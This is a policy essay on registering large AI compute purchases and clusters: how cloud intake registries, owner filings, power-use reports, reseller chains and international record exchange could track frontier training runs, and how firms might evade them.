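Exempting individuals would protect their privacy, but firms could avoid registering by having individuals order for them. The Portuguese company expected to lose €2 million by registering, and was willing to register if avoiding it cost more than that. With an exemption, it might pay an acquaintance €100,000 to place the order. Even if legal advice and the risk of exposure doubled that cost, evasion would cost a tenth as much as registering.

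The provider would have a good chance of noticing this arrangement. At $3 per chip-hour, the order now costs about $26.5 million, and few individuals could explain where they got that much money. The deception is easier with smaller orders. A company could reimburse ten employees for renting 75 chips each and get almost all of the 12 million TPP. Chips in separate accounts would usually lack the fast connections that one large training run needs, but the company could still use them for experiments and smaller models.

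The 2024 US proposal would have created a similar opportunity by exempting American customers. A foreign company could have asked someone in the United States to open the account and then used the chips remotely. Providers would have had to check that customers claiming the exemption were American, which would have made this harder but not impossible.

The safer course is to apply the same threshold to everyone, so that individuals, like companies, would have to register only if they ordered more than that amount. The provider would also ask individuals whether they were ordering for somebody else, and a false answer would be an offence. If the customer named a company, the provider would have to check that company's owners too and file the entry in the company's name.

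## What registration at intake cannot see

xAI trained Grok 4, the largest known run, on chips in its own data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. No provider sold it the compute, so registration at intake would have left the biggest run on record off the register. The rule depends on a sale. It works less well when there is no sale, when the seller is abroad, or when several sellers each supply part of the order.

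### How much of the frontier runs on rented chips

At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of their chips, had a little under half of the compute used by the top five American developers. That share is a first estimate of how much of the frontier an intake registry could cover on its own. It can be checked against the figures in the table, which come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

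| Basis for the estimate | Share on rented chips |
|---|---|
| All compute, median estimates, December 2025 | 49% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic at the bottom of their ranges, the other three at the top | 30% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic at the top of their ranges, the other three at the bottom | 64% |
| Research and training only | 38% to 47% |
| All compute, if Anthropic had already taken over xAI's first data centre | 54% |

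The 49% includes compute that Meta's AI lab probably rented, equivalent to about 91,000 H100s, or around 9% of what the lab used. The true figure would be as low as 30% or as high as 64% only if all five estimates were badly wrong at once.

The estimate of the rented share of research and training compute is rougher. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 900,000 H100s for this work, and Google DeepMind may have used around a million. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on it, assumed here to be 60%. The rented share is 38% if Meta's lab and xAI used all their compute for research and training, and 47% if they used half of it that way.

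The rented share has probably risen since. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's first Memphis data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. Meta's cloud deals could cost it $7 billion to $8 billion a year once all the capacity is running, enough to rent about 640,000 H100s at the price Epoch AI assumes. But Anthropic also planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI was reportedly interested in owning compute too, which would lower the rented share.

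An intake registry alone would therefore cover about half of frontier compute, but it would fully cover only two of the five leading developers. The other three are well known, so regulators at least know whom to ask.

Officials would learn more from the registry about AI developers and users other than the five labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to 12 to 16 million H100s were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and that the five labs probably used less than half of them. Smaller developers of language models, companies that run openly released models, and users in fields such as biology and robotics probably account for much of the rest, and many of them have to rent chips.

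### Owners of large clusters

The simplest way to cover xAI is to make the owner of a large cluster file the record that a provider would have filed. Biden's 2023 order similarly required companies that acquired a cluster capable of 10²⁰ FLOP per second to report its location and total computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes 10²⁰ FLOP per second as a typical threshold in regulatory proposals.

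The order's reporting threshold for clusters, 10²⁰ FLOP per second, equals about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit speed, three times as many as a developer needs for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 90 days. An owner with 90,000 chips would not have had to report the cluster, although the order separately required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. BIS drafted a rule in September 2024 to require regular reports on both clusters and runs, but Trump revoked the order before the agency had finished the rule.

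A new law could apply the same capacity threshold to owners and renters. Owners would file before switching on a cluster and again before a large expansion. This is self-registration, which has the usual weakness that no second company holds a matching record.

Google is a harder case than xAI because it both sells compute and trains models. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used 46% of the company's working AI chips at the end of 2025, though the share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Google has said that around half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, but that half includes chips running Google's own Gemini models for business customers. Outsiders can't tell from these figures how much compute Google has available for training.

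If Google moves 30,000 chips from cloud customers to DeepMind, there may be no contract and no bill. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not be able to avoid the rules by classing its use as internal or failing to name itself as a customer. A law could count the decision to give an in-house lab that many chips as intake, and require the cloud division to file a registry entry before the lab gets access. The heads of the cloud division and DeepMind both report to Google's chief executive, so an auditor should compare the entry with the company's internal allocation records.

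The same rule would cover Amazon and Microsoft, which also build models. According to Epoch AI's analysis, little is known about how much compute they devote to frontier work.

Some developers own their chips but keep them in someone else's building. The landlord supplies space, power and cooling but doesn't sell compute. Mondaq warns that landlords may have wrongly assumed that export controls weren't their concern, and advises them to find out which chips they house, who owns them and who uses them. With that information, a landlord could file a short entry naming the tenant and the amount of power it has reserved.

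### Checking owners against chip sales

An authority could compare an owner's report with the records of whoever sold it the chips. This check would need to cover only a few sellers and, at first, a few buyers. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers made up about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026.

Comparing the chips a company has bought with the chips it is using can give an imprecise measure of unreported chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, but that only 69% were running. The rest, equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, were waiting to be installed. An official making this comparison would find a gap five times the size of Colossus 1, even if Google had reported everything correctly. The authority would need installation dates as well as invoices to tell uninstalled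 chips from unreported ones.

Sales records also miss chips that a company designs for itself. Google's own chips, called TPUs, provide about three-quarters of its AI compute. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by early 2026. The authority would need delivery records from the factories that make these chips.

Sales records are therefore more useful for finding owners that have filed nothing than for checking the exact numbers that other owners have filed. For example, a company that bought 40,000 chips a year ago and does not appear in the register should expect whoever runs the register to contact it.

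### Checking owners against electricity use

Large clusters use so much electricity that the local power company will notice them. Two bills introduced in June 2026, H.R. 9183 in the House and S. 4727 in the Senate, would require data centres to report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026) covers AI data centres above 50 megawatts. Operators would report on matters such as energy, water, pollution and noise, but not on their customers or training runs.

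Other proposals use different thresholds. An amendment on Senator Durbin's website would require data centres of 25 megawatts or more to report their energy and water use to their state. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), a bill on the cost of grid upgrades uses a threshold of 100 megawatts; the House passed it in September, but Senate Democrats blocked it.

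The table converts these thresholds into training runs using Epoch AI's figures for power per chip, which include the rest of the server and its network. It assumes 40% utilisation. The GB200 is a newer Nvidia chip, about two and a half times as fast as the H100.

| Threshold | H100s | FLOP in 90 days | GB200s | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 megawatts | 17,200 | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | 12,000 | 9.3 × 10²⁵ |
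| 50 megawatts | 34,400 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 23,900 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 100 megawatts | 68,800 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 47,800 | 3.7 × 10²⁶ |

These are upper limits, because cooling and other building equipment also use power. By coincidence, an environmental threshold of 50 megawatts is close to what a 10²⁶ FLOP run on H100s would need. With GB200s, a data centre just below the threshold could do almost twice as much computing. A fixed power threshold, like a fixed chip count, therefore allows more computing as chips improve.

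Power use gives only a rough measure of compute. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that this corresponds to between 1.25 million and 2.19 million H100 equivalents.

The reports would also come only once a year, so a developer could start and finish a 90-day run and release the model before the data centre's next report was due. If no report arrived within six months of the deadline, EPA could impose a penalty based on the facility's size and the length of the delay, but the bill gives no amount. An authority could still use the reports to find large AI data centres whose owners had not registered.

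Adding the names of large tenants would make the reports much more useful. The bill would publish the reports, except for confidential commercial information, so the names would have to go to the authority privately. Both bills will have to start again if they don't pass before this Congress ends in January, when Democrats take control of the House. Broadband Breakfast notes that a 2024 version made reporting voluntary, with no power threshold and no penalties.

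### Government facilities

Governments own some AI compute, but nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes data on large American cloud companies, xAI and Chinese customers, with no separate category for governments.

Public research machines are easy to identify because their owners publicise them. JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. If they were all dedicated to one project, they could perform about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. The institution that runs such a machine can register like any other owner and report large projects that outside researchers bring to it.

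A civilian authority is unlikely to receive records from military and intelligence agencies, and the theft of a list of their clusters would be a serious loss. These missing records matter much more in an agreement between countries than in a purely national register. Ministers can ask their own agencies what they are training, but under an agreement each government would also want to know about the clusters that the others had left out.

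If an agency rents from a commercial provider, the provider has a record. The law could require that these entries go to an office with the right security clearance, and that the main register receive only the total capacity.

### Resellers and double counting

Some of CoreWeave's compute reaches users through another seller, and its accounts give a rough idea of how much. Its largest customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 45% of its $2 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft resells some of this capacity and may use some itself, but outsiders can't see the proportions. If only CoreWeave had to file, nearly half of its business could appear under Microsoft's name.

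The remedy is to require every seller to register its direct customer. CoreWeave would name Microsoft, and Microsoft would name the company that rented the chips from it.

An authority that added up the two filings would count the same chips twice. If CoreWeave supplied 32,000 chips to Microsoft, and Microsoft rented them all to one developer, the total would be 64,000. Microsoft should therefore cite the registration number of CoreWeave's filing in its own, as French companies cite their suppliers' declaration numbers when they declare nanomaterials.

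This works as long as every seller in the chain is subject to the law. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the November 2026 export rule also covers customers that train or provide models for restricted companies. But a foreign reseller outside any such rule can decline to name its customer. The provider's entry should then list the user as unknown instead of naming the reseller as the user.

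### Four orders of 8,000 chips

Large developers normally use several providers. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and has also signed deals with Google and Amazon. Anthropic uses Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and SpaceX. These companies would exceed almost any reporting threshold at each of their main providers, so splitting their orders would not keep them off the register.

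Registration could miss a medium-sized customer that splits its rentals among providers. Suppose providers must file whenever a customer rents at least 10,000 chips, and a company rents 8,000 H100s from each of four providers. None of them has to file, although the company has 32,000 chips in total. If it can use them together, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 91 days at 40% utilisation. Even if it can't combine them, each group of 8,000 could train a model with about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, well above the EU's threshold.

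The authority could respond in several ways.

| Change to the rule | What the authority would learn | Cost to privacy | Cost to competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared customer identifier, floor still 10,000 | Nothing, because nobody files | Small, as it only labels records that providers already keep | None |
| Floor of 5,000, no identifier | Four entries of 8,000 chips, which officials may fail to connect | More customers on file | Officials hold more of each provider's customer list |
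| Floor of 5,000 with an identifier | One customer with 32,000 chips | More customers on file, with their dealings linked across providers | Officials could work out providers' shares of the market for large orders |
| Government matching of coded lists | One customer with 32,000 chips; other customers stay as codes | Data on many smaller customers leaves the provider, though without names | Small, if rivals never receive the results |

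Under government matching, each provider would send the authority a code for every customer renting more than a low minimum, such as 1,000 chips, along with the number of chips that customer rented. The authority would add up the numbers for each code and ask for a name only if the total reached 10,000. This protects smaller customers better than an open list but, like coded names for individuals, it needs a separate body to hold the key.

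Providers could also match their customer lists with each other, using the cryptographic methods that Heim and Egan suggest. But a provider would then learn that its customer was also renting heavily from a rival, and its sales team could use that information. For regional compute figures, Heim and Egan recommend sending data one way, from companies to government, to reduce antitrust problems. The same approach would suit customer records.

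Finance already has a shared identifier for companies, the 20-character Legal Entity Identifier. Governments backed it after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008 and regulators struggled to add up the exposures of its many subsidiaries. A compute register could require customers to provide one. Each code identifies a single company, so the authority would still need ownership checks to connect subsidiaries with the same parent.

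Lowering the floor is the most important change. A customer that spreads T chips over k providers must rent at least T / k from one of them, so a floor no higher than T / k guarantees at least one filing. For a customer with 32,500 chips, the floor can be at most 8,125 if the customer uses four providers and 3,250 if it uses ten.

One provider's filing may show only part of a customer's total compute, so the form should ask what else the customer rents or owns. A customer that lied would risk contradicting another provider's records.

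A threshold of 5,000 chips would catch the four orders in the example, and almost no private individual could afford that many. Combined with a shared identifier and a short form, it looks like better value than coded matching, unless officials want to find customers who use far more providers.

### Training across several sites

A developer can spread one training run over more than one data centre. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model this way. It is unclear how many other frontier runs have used several sites, so nobody can reliably estimate the size of this gap in registration.

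When one provider owns all the sites, the gap is easy to close, because the provider can add up everything a customer rents from it. This is harder when a developer combines its own building with rented chips, or rents from several providers at once. If the law applied a separate threshold to each site, a large run split across sites could stay below every threshold.

Laws that count connected sites together have to define "connected". The November export rule counts "linked data centers", and Morrison Foerster lists how to add them up as a key issue for companies to raise in public comments. S. 4727 refers to "otherwise connected sites" without defining the phrase. If an internet connection were enough, almost all the world's data centres would count as a single facility.

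A register can avoid the problem by counting each customer's total capacity, owned and rented, wherever the chips are. The customer would then state which sites a planned run would use. If the customer left out a site, the register's figure for its total capacity would still be right.

### Providers abroad

The five largest owners of AI compute are all American, and Epoch AI calculates that they had 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. An American law that covered their data centres at home and abroad could therefore reach that share, plus the compute of smaller companies such as CoreWeave. No other country has similar reach. A Portuguese law could cover providers that do business in Portugal, but Portugal would struggle to get records from a provider in Singapore with no Portuguese office or customers.

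The United States can also use its control over chips to influence foreign providers. WilmerHale points out that the November export rule imposes duties on data-centre operators abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions and tighter controls on the chips they can buy.

Pressure of this kind provokes political opposition. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips. The Trump administration abandoned it four months later, amid protests from companies and American allies, as Morrison Foerster recounts.

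Governments could instead exchange records, as tax authorities already do. Under the Common Reporting Standard, banks in more than 100 countries and territories report foreign customers' accounts to their own tax authority, which passes the information to the customer's home country. If the Portuguese company rented its chips from a reseller in Spain, the reseller would file in Spain and the Spanish authority would send the entry to Portugal. For this to work, countries would need to use the same form, customer identifier and capacity measure.

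Heim and colleagues think the success of their oversight scheme depends on many countries adopting it, but an exchange could start with far fewer. A few companies own most of the chips, so the United States and a handful of countries with large data centres could cover most of the rental market. The United States would still have to persuade its partners that its agencies would not use the records to help American companies.

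Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a much broader scheme, a worldwide registry of chips that records each chip's owners and includes identity checks on buyers. They draw on the treaties that control nuclear and chemical weapons. They want governments to be able to halt dangerous training runs, which would also require inspections and technical limits on the chips themselves. They do not claim that governments have the political will for this yet. Even without those powers, a chip registry would help officials find clusters that their owners had not disclosed.

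### Whether customers would leave

Cloud companies have warned since 2021 that identity checks would drive customers to foreign providers. Heim and Egan similarly warned that a blanket ban on Chinese customers would shift demand to countries with looser rules, encourage China to develop its own technology, and leave the United States with less influence and information. They thought checks on the largest customers would do much less damage.

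No country has introduced general registration at intake, so there is no direct test of whether it would drive customers abroad. The closest case in the chip trade is the shift of demand from China to Southeast Asian data centres that National Law Review describes. Customers will evidently cross borders for compute, and providers will build for them within a few years. But these customers were banned from buying the best chips, which is a far stronger reason to move than having to register.

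After the G20 pressed tax havens to sign information-sharing treaties, the economists Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman studied deposits in the havens. They reported in 2014 that tax evaders tended to move their money to havens without a treaty with their home country instead of bringing it home. Some AI customers would probably react to registration the same way, though finding 32,000 chips elsewhere is much harder than moving a bank deposit.

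The chip shortage is a strong reason to expect the largest customers to stay. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent compute from xAI, a direct competitor. A developer willing to let a rival know how much compute it uses is unlikely to turn down scarce capacity to keep the same information from a government.

Price differences also matter more as orders grow. A foreign provider that charged 2% more would add about $4 million to the cost of a $210 million run, roughly twice what the Portuguese company expected to lose by registering. On an order a tenth of that size, the same 2% would add about $400,000. The comparison is not exact, because a larger developer's secrets may be worth more. Still, customers with smaller orders and a strong wish for secrecy are the most likely to leave, and officials also know least about them.

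A company might accept a form that takes an afternoon, but stricter rules might lead it to look abroad for computing power if it had to wait six weeks for a reply or expected officials to leak its plans.

Companies with enough capital and time could also leave their cloud provider by buying their own chips. A rule that covered only rented chips would give them an extra reason to buy. If owners had to file the same information at the same threshold, buying would not exempt them from registration.

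It may be hard to tell whether a registration rule has driven customers away. Anthropic was already planning to buy chips, and Meta was already renting more, without any such rule. An authority should measure how much compute customers own, rent at home and rent abroad for at least a year before registration begins. Without those figures, companies could blame the register for moves they had already planned, and officials could deny that it had caused others.
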